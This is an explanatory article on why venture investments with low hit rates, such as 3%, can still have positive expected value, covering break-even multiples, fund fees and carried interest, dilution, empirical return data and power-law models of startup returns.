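# Why a 3% Success Rate Can Still Be a Good Venture Investment: The Expected Value of Bets That Mostly Fail

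## Why can a bet that usually fails be worth making?

A long shot is a bet with a low chance of success and a payoff many times the stake. Venture capital, which buys shares in young private companies, consists largely of long shots. Many of the companies lose their investors' money, but a few return enough to cover the losses. Decision theory and finance both judge such bets by their expected value.

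Suppose an investor makes 100 bets of $1 each. Ninety-seven return nothing, and the other three return $50 apiece. The investor has paid $100 and received $150, an average return of $1.50 per dollar, even though each bet had a 97% chance of returning nothing.

Investors describe such results in multiples. A multiple is the money returned divided by the money invested, so 1x is the stake back, 0x is a total loss, and each winner here made 50x. A hit is an investment that returns at least some stated multiple. The multiple has to come with the word, because an investment that made 7x is a hit at 5x and a miss at 10x. The hit rate is the share of investments that are hits, here 3% at 50x. The expected value is the average payoff of a bet, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Per dollar staked, it comes to

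0.03 × 50 + 0.97 × 0 = 1.5x

and anything above 1x is a gain.

The hit rate alone doesn't determine whether a bet is worth making. If it stays at 3% but winners return 20x instead of 50x, the expected value drops to 0.6x, a loss of 40 cents on the dollar. The bet breaks even when winners return about 33x. A bet can also win nearly always and still lose money. Suppose a bet earns 2% on the stake 97 times in 100 and loses the whole stake the other three times. Its expected value is 0.97 × 1.02, or 0.99x, a loss of about 1%. An investor who kept making it would typically collect about thirty small gains before a loss that outweighs them all.

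### Small losses, open-ended gains

A bet with a 3% chance of success can be worth making because the investor can gain far more than they can lose. By law, shareholders are not liable for the company's debts, so the owner of a $1 share can lose at most $1, while the share's value has no upper limit. A lender to the same company can gain only the interest but can lose the whole loan. If 97 borrowers in 100 fail, no plausible interest rate on the other three makes up the loss, which is one reason startups sell shares instead of borrowing. A short seller, who borrows a share and sells it in the hope of buying it back for less, is in an even worse position, because they can gain at most $1 on a $1 share but lose $49 if the price rises to $50.

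In his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos wrote that one should take a 10% chance of a 100x payoff every time, even though the bet will fail nine times in ten. The expected value of such a bet is 10 times the stake. His advice holds when the stake is small relative to the bettor's wealth, because someone who puts everything on one such bet has a 90% chance of going broke.

### How a venture fund works

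People financed ventures this way long before anyone spoke of venture capital. In the 1840s, agents in New Bedford, Massachusetts, raised money from companies and rich individuals to send out whaling ships. About 30% of the voyages lost money, and returns were skewed towards the top agents, according to *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016), an explainer from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The modern industry dates from 1946, when Georges Doriot and others founded the American Research and Development Corporation, which raised money from institutions as well as wealthy families.

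A venture fund is a pool of money that lasts about ten years. Nearly all of the money comes from limited partners, who are outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments, foundations and insurers. They promise a sum at the start, and the managers collect it as they find companies to back, mostly in the first three to five years. The managers typically put in about 1% themselves and make every investment decision.

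The fund receives new shares in the company in return for its money. No exchange lists these shares, so the fund can't sell them whenever it likes. It waits for an exit, which is a sale of the company or a stock-market listing that turns the private stake into money or tradable shares. In the first half of 2026, for example, SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion and a buyer announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey from a data firm and the American venture trade association. Funds can also sell their shares to another investor while the company is still private. NVCA reported that these secondary sales returned nearly as much money as exits did in 2025.

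The managers charge an annual fee, usually 1 to 2.5%, which pays for rent and salaries. They also keep a share of the profits, called carried interest. Vault's *The Traditional Venture Capital Fund*, an introductory guide, puts the usual share at 20%, payable once the limited partners have recovered their money. Without the fee, a fund that turned $100 into $150 would make $50, of which the managers would keep $10, and the limited partners would receive $140. The limited partners' net return, after fees and carried interest, is always lower than the gross return on the investments.

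Carried interest is also an asymmetric payoff, more so than the shares, because the managers have so little of their own money in the fund. A fund might choose between two strategies for investing $100. One returns $120 for certain. The other returns $1,000 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The limited partners do better with the first, which pays them $116, than with the second, which pays them $82 on average. But the managers' carried interest is only $4 under the first and averages $18 under the second. Managers who lose a whole fund struggle to raise another, which makes long shots less tempting. Still, a manager's enthusiasm for long shots is weak evidence that they suit the limited partners.

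### The Babe Ruth effect

The idea that a low hit rate can go with good results got its usual name from *The Babe Ruth Effect* (Mauboussin and Bartholdson, 2002), a note for clients of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston. The note describes a company that employed about 20 portfolio managers and disliked their combined results. The company's treasurer reasoned that even random picking would yield a portfolio in which half the stocks beat the S&P 500, so he scored each manager by the percentage of their stocks that beat the index and fired the low scorers. He kept one low scorer because his total return was among the best in the group, and called him in to explain the discrepancy.

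A bet that usually fails can be worth making because returns depend on how much an investor wins when right, not only on how often the investor is right. If an investor puts equal sums into four stocks, and three fall by 5% while the fourth rises by 60%, only a quarter of the picks make money but the portfolio gains about 11%. Mauboussin and Bartholdson named this the Babe Ruth effect, after the 1920s home-run hitter who also struck out often.

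The trader and writer Nassim Taleb recalls telling colleagues that the market had a 70% chance of rising over the following week, while he was betting heavily on a fall. His colleagues thought he was contradicting himself. But he expected a rise to be about 1% and a fall to be about 10%, so the market's expected move was (0.7 × 1%) − (0.3 × 10%), or −2.3%, and he expected to make money overall even though he would be wrong most weeks.

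Whether a bet is good depends on its price as well as its chance of winning, a point Mauboussin and Bartholdson took from Steven Crist of the *Daily Racing Form*. A horse with an even chance of winning is a good bet if a winning dollar returns $2.20, for an expected value of 1.1 times the stake, and a bad one if it returns $1.80, for 0.9 times the stake. Crist suspected that many bettors pick a horse they like and hope for the best on the price.

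Expected value multiplies frequency by payoff, so Mauboussin and Bartholdson go too far when they write that the frequency of correctness "does not matter". A drop in the hit rate from 3% to 2% would erase the profit, and so would a drop in the winners' return from 50x to 33x. The treasurer's measure, the batting average, follows total return fairly well when gains and losses are all of similar size, but it fails when a few results are much larger than the others. Venture capital is an extreme case. The five largest exits made up 86.6% of the total value of American exits in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Bezos also saw the limit of the baseball comparison, since a swing can bring in four runs at most and a business can occasionally score 1,000.

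In *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, the venture investor Chris Dixon (2015) reported that the best funds lost money on their deals more often than good funds did.

### Why people resist it

Mauboussin and Bartholdson blamed human nature for the reluctance to make such bets. They cited prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose under risk, for the finding that a loss has about two and a half times the impact of an equal gain. This loss aversion is strong enough to make someone decline the 3% bet. A $1 stake has a 3% chance of gaining $49, which averages $1.47, and a 97% chance of losing $1, which averages $0.97. The bet would earn 50 cents on average, but someone who counts every lost dollar two and a half times feels the average loss as $2.43 and declines. Anyone who counts lost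 dollars more than about 1.5 times would do the same.

People who weigh losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains would refuse the bet. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average weight of 1.96, which is enough for a refusal. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models, cites two lower estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies, and Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the Brown data and found only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size. At either of these figures, the typical person would take the bet. This calculation is crude, and it leaves out another part of prospect theory, which is that people give small chances too much weight. That draws them towards long shots such as lottery tickets.

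People also differ in how they weigh losses. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin flip that would win them $10 or cost them $12. Although the bet loses $1 on average, 60% took it, compared with 28% of University of Pittsburgh students, who are typical subjects for psychology experiments. A general taste for gambling does not explain the gap, since only 39% of the representative sample preferred a coin flip for $15 to a sure $5.90. Across three such surveys, about half of the respondents were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept bets like this that lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Treasurers and pension trustees presumably resemble the students more than the public, so loss aversion may still explain their reluctance to fund long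 shots, though the surveys did not study them separately.

Timing makes matters worse, whatever the investor's psychology, because startups that fail often do so within a few years, while winners take much longer to sell. Investors have held nearly half of all unicorns, private companies worth over $1 billion, for at least nine years, according to *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), which also estimates that limited partners have paid in $169 billion more than they have received since 2022. After four years, 50 of the 100 stakes might have failed, with none of the winners sold. The final result may still be 1.5x, but at that point the investor would have 50 losses and no gains to show a board.

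### Good decisions and good outcomes

A decision is good if it was sound given what the investor could know at the time, but its outcome also depends on luck. One investor buys ten $1 stakes, each with a 3% chance of returning 50x, and loses all ten, which happens 74% of the time. Another buys a single $1 stake with a 3% chance of returning 20x, and it succeeds. The second investor is $19 richer but made the worse decision, because that bet loses an average of 40 cents per dollar when repeated.

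A single failure reveals almost nothing about whether an investment was worth making. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be of a good kind, with a 3% chance of returning 50x, or of a bad kind, with a 1% chance and an expected value of 0.5x. Because the good kind fails 97% of the time and the bad kind 99%, a failure lowers the probability that the investment was of the good kind only from 50% to 49.5%. A success raises it to 75%. Venture investors plan for losses accordingly. SaaStr's *When a VC Investment Fails*, a post from a site for software founders, puts the usual allowance at around 40% of the companies and 20% of the money.

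An investor who judges bets by their outcomes will also become cautious in the wrong way. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Venture Capitalists Should Invest Like Poker Players* separates false positives, the companies an investor backed that failed, from false negatives, the winners the investor missed. A false positive costs $1 and everybody sees it, while the $49 lost by missing a 50x winner never appears in the accounts. Suppose the investor with the 100 stakes adopts stricter standards after a bad year and rejects one of the three winners. The remaining two bring in $100, so the new standards must also exclude 33 of the 97 losers to get back to 1.5x.

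Because a good bet can still lose, any investor can call a loss a good decision with bad luck, and the claim is hard to refute because nobody knows a startup's true chances. Mauboussin and Bartholdson open their note with the gambling theorist Richard Epstein, who would rather "lose intelligently than win ignorantly". An investor who wants credit for losing intelligently needs to have written down the expected hit rate and payoff before placing the bet, so that somebody else can check them against what happened.

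## How large must the winners be if only 3% of bets succeed?

An investor who has written down a hit rate can work out how much the hits have to pay. Suppose a share p of the bets succeed, each success returns M times the stake, and every other bet returns nothing. The expected value is then p × M per dollar, and the investor gets the stake back on average when p × M = 1. The break-even multiple, meaning the payoff a hit must bring for the expected value to equal the stake, is therefore

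M = 1/p

At a 3% hit rate, the break-even multiple M is 1/0.03, or 33.3x. It is 10x at a 10% hit rate and 100x at 1%. M is an average, so the winners don't all have to reach it. Three winners in 100 bets of $1 must return $100 in total. They could do this with three returns of 33.3x, or with one of 80x and two of 10x.

In real investments, failed companies often return part of the money, which lowers the break-even multiple. But waiting, fees and the sale of new shares to later investors mean the winners must grow more, and together these have a much larger effect.

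### Money back from the misses

If the misses return m on average, the expected value is pM + (1 − p)m. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for M gives

M = (1 − (1 − p)m) / p

Suppose an investor again makes 100 bets of $1, but recovers 30 cents per dollar of misses (m = 0.3). The 97 misses return $29.10, so the three hits must return the other $70.90, or about 23.6x each, for the investor to break even. At this hit rate, every additional 10 cents recovered per dollar of misses lowers the break-even multiple by about 3.

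A recovery of 30 cents is optimistic for outright failures. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding from the investment platform AngelList that investments returning less than the stake lost 81% on average. Recovering 19 cents on the dollar puts the break-even multiple at 27x. But a miss can still make money. If an investor counts only 50x as a hit, a company that returned 8x is a miss, and a few of those raise m considerably. The investor therefore has to use the same definition of a hit when estimating p and m.

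### Ten years of waiting

Getting the stake back after ten years is not really breaking even, because the money could have earned something elsewhere. American common stocks returned an average of 10.1% a year from 1926 through 2025, against 3.3% for Treasurys, according to figures from the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder that appear in Morrow (2026), in *The last century was great for US stocks*. A dollar that earns 10% a year for ten years grows to 1.1¹⁰, or $2.59. If the alternative earns a rate r for T years, and misses return nothing, the hits must reach

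M = (1 + r)ᵀ / p

which is 2.59/0.03, or about 86x. If the misses return 0.3x at the end of the ten years, the figure is still 77x. Against Treasurys it would be only 46x, but that comparison flatters the long shot, since Treasurys carry almost no risk.

Ten years is a realistic wait. The median unicorn takes 9.2 years to exit, according to a PitchBook figure cited in Marquette Associates' *The VC Convergence Era*. Each extra year raises the required multiple by 10%, so it goes from 54x for a five-year wait to 139x for a fifteen-year wait.

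If the 100 bets took ten years to turn $100 into $150, they returned only 4.1% a year, while the same $100 in stocks at 10% would have become $259. The 1.5x multiple doesn't show this because it leaves out how long the money was invested. *Teaching Note on Valuation of High-Technology Ventures* (Byers and Chien, 2019) converts several multiples into annual returns. Tripling the money is a return of 44.2% a year if it takes three years, 24.6% if it takes five, and 11.6% if it takes ten, which is only a little better than stocks.

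Schoar (2011), in *New Venture Valuation*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives an example of how a delayed exit lowers an investor's annual return. An investor puts $5M into a company that should be worth $100M in five years and expects to own 38% of it by then, for a return of 7.6x, or 50% a year. If the exit happens two years late, the company has to raise its next round at a lower valuation, and the investor ends up with 35.8%. The multiple falls only slightly, to 7.2x, but the annual return drops to 32.5%.

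Venture investors often allow for failure by demanding a very high annual return instead of assigning it a probability. Byers and Chien put this return at more than 50% for young startups, and Schoar gives a range of 25% to 80%. She argues that such rates can't be a reward for risk in the usual sense, because the rate under standard finance theory would be well below 25%. One reason she gives for the high rates is that investors start from forecasts in which the company meets its targets, and use a high rate to correct crudely for the chance that it won't.

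Demanding a higher return to make up for failures is a crude adjustment. A return of 50% a year for five years multiplies an investment by 7.6. An investor content with an average of 10% a year needs a multiple of only 1.61, so demanding 50% makes up for failures only if at least 21% of the companies succeed. With a 3% success rate, the investor would have to demand 122% a year on a five-year investment or 56% a year on a ten-year one, so no single rate works for both. Schoar prefers to set out the possible scenarios explicitly, which for a long shot means writing down p, the probability of success.

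The multiples that investors say they require are also too small for a 3% hit rate. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, a survey of hundreds of venture capitalists by Gompers, Gornall and their co-authors, found that those who set a required multiple asked for 5.5x on average, and early-stage investors for 7.5x. If an investor expects 7.5x from a company that meets its plan, and the other companies return nothing, just over 13% of the companies must meet their plans for the investor to break even. At a 3% hit rate, the investor would lose more than three-quarters of the money.

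### Fees and carried interest

Limited partners need larger winners than the managers' results suggest, because part of their money never reaches a company. Suppose they commit $100M to a fund that charges 2% a year for ten years. The fees take $20M and leave $80M to invest. The median annual fee is 2% and the median carried interest is 20% in Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025), which draws on about 2,000 private funds, though the 2% covers only the years when a fund is investing.

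Suppose the limited partners want 3x, or $300M. The managers keep 20% of everything above the original $100M, so if the investments bring in P (in millions of dollars), then

P − 0.2 × (P − 100) = 300

and P is $350M. The managers take $50M of that in carried interest, on top of the $20M in fees. A return of $350M on the $80M invested is 4.4x, and if 3% of the investments supply all of it, each hit must average about 146x. Without fees or carried interest, 100x would have been enough.

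A 3x return over a decade amounts to 11.6% a year, which is not an excessive target. Matching stocks at 10% a year would still require the fund to bring in $299M, or about 125x per hit. Just returning the limited partners' $100M takes 42x per hit. These figures slightly overstate the returns needed, because limited partners pay in over several years, so their money is in the fund for less than the full ten.

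Fred Wilson, a co-founder of Union Square Ventures, published the plan for the firm's first fund in AVC's *Venture Fund Economics* (2008). The plan has the same structure, with $20M in fees, $80M invested and $322M in proceeds, or 4x on the money invested. Wilson puts the limited partners' multiple at 2.56x, although subtracting the $44M in carried interest from the proceeds leaves them $278M, or about 2.8x. He usually planned to lose the whole investment on a third of the companies, get the money back on another third, and make the profit on the rest. For the fund to reach 4x, that last third must average about 11x. With a 3% hit rate and nothing from the misses, the winners would have to average 134x.

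The required multiple depends on fees, which Wilson notes typically fall after the first five years. Fees of 2% for five years and 1% for the next five total $15M, which lowers the required multiple from 146x to 137x. Funds also pay operating expenses. Carta found that the median fund of $1M to $10M spent 3.4% of its size on these within five years, compared with 1% for funds above $100M.

### From a multiple to a company's value

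To judge whether a required multiple is realistic, an investor has to work out what the company would need to be worth. Payne (2011), in *Valuations 101*, traces the usual method to William Sahlman of Harvard Business School, who described it in 1987. If the company raises no more money, the multiple is its value at exit divided by its valuation when the investor bought in, including the new money. For example, an investor who pays $1M for a tenth of a company values it at $10M and gets 100x if it sells for $1B.

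Most successful startups do raise money again, and they do it by issuing new shares. The early investor still owns the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller fraction of the company. This is dilution, and it adds a term:

multiple = (value at exit × fraction of the original stake kept) / valuation at purchase

If later rounds cut the investor's 10% to 5%, then a 100x return, or $100M, requires a company worth $2B.

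Dilution reduces an investor's share of a company, but it isn't a loss in itself. If the company raises money at an $80M valuation by selling 18% of its shares, the investor's 10% shrinks to 8.2%, but that stake is now worth $6.6M. Ignoring dilution, however, leads people to overestimate returns by assuming that a company worth 100 times more has made the investor 100 times richer.

Halving the stake is a fair assumption. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, reports that the median stake software companies sold in recent funding rounds was 18% at Series A, 12% at Series B, just under 10% at Series C and 8% at Series D. A seed investor, who invests before Series A, would keep about 60% of the original stake after all four rounds. Companies also issue shares to employees. If those shares come to 15% of the company by the exit, as in one of Schoar's examples, the investor keeps about 51%.

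The $10M valuation, however, is now low. Walker's median for a software company's seed round is $24.3M, at which a 100x return requires a $4.9B exit if dilution again takes half. The most expensive 5% of seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026 started at about $200M, at which a 100x return would require a $40B exit. The same $2B exit that returns 100x to someone who bought at $10M returns 41x at $24.3M and 5x at $200M. A higher price therefore reduces the expected return, as a lower hit rate does, though cheaper companies may also be worse.

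A fund with a 3% hit rate needs an average return of 146x on its hits for its limited partners to triple their money. The average hit must then reach $2.9B if the fund bought at a $10M valuation, or $7.1B if it bought at the current median. Exits of that size are scarce. Only 17 unicorns, startups valued at $1B or more, went public in 2025, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), though others exit through a sale.

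Multiples above 100x do occur. Farina and colleagues mention a return of about 400x for Index Ventures on the design-software company Figma, and an estimated 20,000x on the first angel investment in Google. If a fund makes 100 equal investments and one returns 400x, its other two winners need to return only 19x each for the three to average 146x. But an investor who plans on three winners in every hundred averaging 146x is assuming results close to the best in the industry.

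### When the hit rate is wrong

All of these calculations use 3% as if it were known, but it is the number an investor knows least about. If winners return 50x, a true hit rate of 2% only breaks even, and 1% loses half the money. An investor with a 30% hit rate at 5x has the same expected return of 1.5x as one with 3% at 50x, but if the true rate is 29% instead of 30%, the return falls only to 1.45x.

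The table gives the expected value per dollar staked when misses return nothing, before any allowance for time or fees.

| Hit rate | 10x | 20x | 33x | 50x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.30 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

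Fourteen of the 25 combinations at least return the money invested. Only five beat the 2.59x that stocks would have earned in ten years at 10%, and only three reach the 3.7x that a fund must make on its investments for its limited partners to match stocks after fees. At a 3% hit rate, a portfolio falls short of 3.7x even with 100x winners.

Few venture investors seem to check their records closely enough to notice such an error. In the survey by Gompers, Gornall and their co-authors, 11% of respondents said they analyzed their past investments quantitatively, and 17% of early-stage investors used no financial metrics at all when choosing new ones.

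Farina and colleagues, who work at the venture firm Moonfire Ventures, tested what happens when the assumed returns are slightly too high. They simulated funds using a formula fitted to past venture returns, in which about 3% of investments return 10x or more, and a more pessimistic version, in which about 1.3% do. Adding companies to an average fund made a loss less likely under the first formula but more likely under the second, because in the second case the fund was buying more investments that usually lost money.

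### A fund of average outcomes

In *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, the venture investor Seth Levine (2014) imagined a $100M fund that invested equally in 20 companies and got exactly the average mix of results. He took that mix from the venture firm Correlation Ventures' data on more than 21,000 financings. The fund would have brought in about $206M before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year.

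In the data, 4% of financings returned 10x or more, which works out to 0.8 of a company in a fund of 20. The roughly $4M invested in that fraction returned almost $100M, or about 25x, which was nearly half of the fund's total proceeds. At a 4% hit rate, a 25x return on the winners is just enough to break even if the other companies return nothing. The fund doubled its money because the investments that returned less than 10x still averaged about 1.1x. Levine cautions that the data count financings, not companies, so a company that raised money several times appears more than once.

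The fund's average return of 10% a year before fees is about what stocks have returned without fees. If the fund had spent $20M on fees and invested the other $80M in the same mix, it would have brought in $165M. The limited partners would have received $152M after carried interest, which is a return of between 5% and 6% a year with the same timing.

The figure of 0.8 winners per fund is an average, and a real fund has a whole number of winners. With $4M in each company, a fund with one 25x winner would pay its limited partners about $167M, while a fund with none would return about $88M of their $100M.

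## How often do venture investments succeed, and how much do the winners return?

About one venture investment in 25 returns 10x or more, and roughly half to two-thirds lose money. Funds rarely publish results deal by deal, so these figures come from private records, which differ in what they include and what qualifies as a hit.

### What the records count

Correlation Ventures, whose mix of results Levine used for his average fund, counts financings, each of which is one round of investment in one company. Of the 21,000 financings it counted from 2004 to 2013, 65% returned less than 1x, 10% returned 5x or more, and 4% returned 10x or more. Correlation later repeated the count for 2009 to 2018, covering more than 27,000 investments according to Farina and colleagues. Levine reports in *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* that almost two-thirds of these financings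 lost money and fewer than 4% reached 10x, even though markets had been strong. More than half of the dollars invested also lost money. The two periods share five years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Successful companies raise more rounds, so counting financings overstates the share of companies that succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) instead counts companies, using American startups in a commercial database that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. For each startup, it divides what investors received at the exit by everything they had put in. About 55% of the startups lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than 5x produced about half of all the money returned.

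A company-level multiple can hide a large hit, though. Suppose a startup raises $1M from its first investors, who make 50x, and $49M from later ones, who make 3x. Together they put in $50M and get back $197M, so the company counts as a 3.9x and falls short of a 5x threshold despite the first investors' 50x. This may partly explain why Kerr and colleagues find a hit rate of 6% at 5x, while Correlation finds 10%.

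Kerr and colleagues also had to guess many outcomes, because the database often lacked sale prices. They assumed that acquisitions without a price returned 1.5x, though their own research suggested that most were fire sales, so the true share of losers is probably above 55%. They assumed that companies still listed as private, with no new money for three years, returned 0.25x. Their results held up under a wide range of other assumptions. They also cite figures that Sahlman published in 2010 for eleven early-stage venture firms, which lost money on 64% of their investments and made more than 5x on 8%. That 8% produced about 60% of the money returned.

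Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985, gave its data to Dixon. About 6% of the investments, which received 4.5% of the dollars, produced about 60% of the returns. A dollar in those investments returned about 13 times as much as the average dollar in the pool. If the whole pool had doubled its money, the winners would have returned about 27 times their cost on average.

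*Some more data on Venture outcomes* (Levine, 2014) reports a similar record from StepStone, a limited partner in Levine's firm. It covers more than 3,000 exited companies, with over $20B invested between 1971 and 2012. Funds smaller than $250M made more than 3x on 23% of their companies and lost money on a little over half. Funds larger than $500M made 3x on fewer than 10% and lost money on almost 72%. This is surprising because large funds tend to buy into older companies, which should fail less often. Limited partners choose their funds, and StepStone considers its record better than the industry average.

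| Record | Period | Unit | Lost money | Hit rate | Hits' share of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures | 2004–2013 | financing | 65% | 10% at 5x, 4% at 10x | |
| Correlation Ventures, repeated | 2009–2018 | financing | almost two-thirds | under 4% at 10x | |
| Kerr and colleagues | first funded 1985–2009 | company | about 55% | 6% above 5x | about 50% |
| Sahlman's eleven firms | published 2010 | a firm's investment | 64% | 8% above 5x | about 60% |
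| Horsley Bridge | since 1985 | a fund's investment | | 6%, multiple not stated | about 60% |
| StepStone, funds under $250M | 1971–2012 | company | just over 50% | 23% above 3x | |
| StepStone, funds over $500M | 1971–2012 | company | almost 72% | under 10% above 3x | |

A 3% hit rate is therefore close to the industry's rate if a hit means a 10x return. It would be poor if a hit meant 5x and disastrous if it meant 3x. All of these records may also be missing unreported failures, which would make the true rates lower.

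### How concentrated the gains are

*Venture Capital Disrupts Itself*, a study by Cambridge Associates, an adviser to large investors, identifies the 100 venture investments made in each year from 1995 to 2012 that gained the most. It measures gains in dollars, as an investment's value minus its cost. The top 100 accounted for at least 72% of venture capital's total net gains in every year. In seven of the 18 years, they accounted for more than 100%, because the other investments lost money as a group. Among investments made in 2001, the top 100 gained $2.17 for every dollar of total net gain, and the rest lost $1.17.

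On average, investments that returned 5x or more produced 85% of the top 100's gains. In most years, investments that returned 10x or more produced at least 60% of those gains.

Cambridge Associates drew a fairly optimistic conclusion because the winners changed from year to year. An average of 61 venture firms held at least one of the top 100 investments each year. After 1999, the investments ranked 11th to 100th supplied 60% of the top 100's gains. Although a few investments earn nearly all the money, a limited partner in those years could own some of them without having to invest in the same ten firms.

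### Great funds lose money more often than good ones

Dixon grouped the funds in the Horsley Bridge data by performance and plotted the share of each group's investments that lost money. The curve is U-shaped because both the best funds and the bad funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than the good funds did. It is still U-shaped when he weights the investments by dollars.

Great funds made up for their losses with larger wins. Dixon defines a home run as an investment that returns more than 10x. Great funds had more home runs, and theirs averaged almost 70x, compared with around 20x in good funds. If 3% of a fund's investments are home runs, they return $2.10 per dollar the fund invested at an average of 70x, and 60 cents at an average of 20x.

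Kerr and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of one large, successful venture firm, which lost money on about 60% of its investments and made more than 5x on 10%. Both shares were higher than in their national startup data. The scores the firm's partners gave companies when investing barely predicted which ones would succeed.

The U shape is weaker evidence for boldness than it may seem. Suppose cautious funds lose money on 40% of their investments and always return about 2x, while bold funds lose money on 60% and return either 0.5x or 5x. The best and worst funds will then be bold and the middle ones cautious, which produces the U even if no manager has any skill. So a fund can lose often and still have excellent results, but it can't improve its results just by losing more often.

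### The power law

Venture investors usually describe this pattern as a power law, a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a fixed power of that value. If x_min is the smallest possible return, the chance that a return X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α sets how quickly large returns become rare. At α = 2, returns above 100x are a tenth as common as returns above 10x, and returns above 1,000x are a tenth as common again. Some writers quote α − 1 instead, but α is the usual choice in venture research. It is the exponent of the density, which gives the relative likelihood of each return:

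f(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^−α

The average of a power law can be infinite. To see why, split the returns into bands, from 1x to 10x, from 10x to 100x, and so on. At α = 2, each band is ten times rarer than the one below it, but its returns are ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount to the average. There is no top band, so the sum never stops growing. Below 2, each band adds more than the last. Above 2, each band adds less, and the average settles at

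mean = x_min × (α − 1) / (α − 2)

When the power-law exponent α is just above 2, the average return settles slowly as larger returns are included. Each tenfold band of returns adds half as much to the average as the band below it at α = 2.3, and 89% as much at α = 2.05.

Othman (2020) points out in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* that if the average return were infinite, any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. In practice, the size of the economy limits returns. An investor who invests in a startup at the current median seed valuation of $24.3M, and keeps half of the original stake, makes 1,000x only if the company reaches a valuation of $49B.

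### Estimates of the exponent

Othman estimated α from 1,808 pre-Series C investments made through AngelList. Each was at least a year old, and the startup had since exited or changed in value. Investments that lost money did not follow a power law, so he fitted the curve only to the profitable ones and got an exponent of about 2.3. The estimate therefore describes how large the wins are, not how often they happen.

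He also tested the log-normal distribution, which results if a company's value rises and falls by random percentages. It matched the data up to about 10x but underestimated the share of larger returns. The best AngelList investment had returned more than 100x, which would be virtually impossible under the log-normal.

That is good evidence for some kind of heavy tail, but not for a precise exponent. Only 1% of the profitable investments, at most 18, reached 22x, while a power law starting at 1x with an exponent of 2.3 would put 1.8% of them there. Some of the gains were also marks, which are a fund's estimates for stakes it had not sold. AngelList generally based them on the price of the company's latest funding round.

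The formula that Farina and colleagues used for their simulated funds also covers losing investments. They drew on the Correlation, AngelList and Horsley Bridge data and some private data of their own, and chose α = 2.05 with a minimum return of 0.35x. Few losing investments actually return as much as 35 cents on the dollar, so they stretched the part of the curve between 0.35x and 1x to cover 0x to 1x.

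The formula agrees fairly well with what Correlation counted.

| Return | Share of investments under the formula | Share in Correlation's data, 2004–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| above 1x | 33% | 35% |
| above 5x | 6.1% | 10% |
| above 10x | 3.0% | 4% |
| above 50x | 0.5% | |
| above 100x | 0.26% | |
| above 1,000x | 0.02% | |

If the formula is right, only about one investment in 180 returns more than 50x, so an investor who expects 3% to do so is overestimating the hit rate more than fivefold. It is more plausible that 3% will reach 10x and that those winners will average 50x, which is between the winners' averages for Dixon's good and great funds. But if the other investments return nothing, the winners would need to average 146x for limited partners to triple their money.

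### An average that depends on returns almost nobody has seen

The formula gives believable hit rates, but its average is not believable. Returns above 1x contribute

(1.05 / 0.05) × 0.35^1.05 = 21 × 0.332, or about 7.0x

and returns below 1x add another 0.2x, for an average of 7.2x per dollar invested. An investor could buy startups at random and do far better than the 3.7x that a fund must make for its limited partners to match stocks after fees.

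Under the formula, 59% of that 7.2x average comes from investments that return more than 20,000x, the estimated return on the first angel investment in Google. Returns that high may never have occurred. Farina and colleagues therefore also ran versions with a cap, counting any higher return as equal to the cap. A cap of 1,000x affects only about one investment in 4,250, but it lowers the average by almost two-thirds, to 2.5x. With a cap of 100x, the average is 1.9x, close to the 2.06x before fees that Levine calculated for a fund with Correlation's mix of results.

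Returns above 100x happen, but the largest tend to be on small sums. Othman mentions Peter Thiel's half-million-dollar investment in Facebook, which made him around $1.1B, or 2,200x. Sequoia Capital's $12.5M investment in Google in 1999 was worth over $4B by 2005, a return of 320x according to Kerr and colleagues. A fund with hundreds of millions of dollars to invest can't put much of it into deals the size of Thiel's.

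The average is also sensitive to the exponent. With the same minimum return and no cap, raising α from 2.05 to 2.1 cuts the average from 7.2x to 3.7x, though the share of investments above 10x drops only from 3.0% to 2.5%. At AngelList's α of 2.3, the average is 1.3x.

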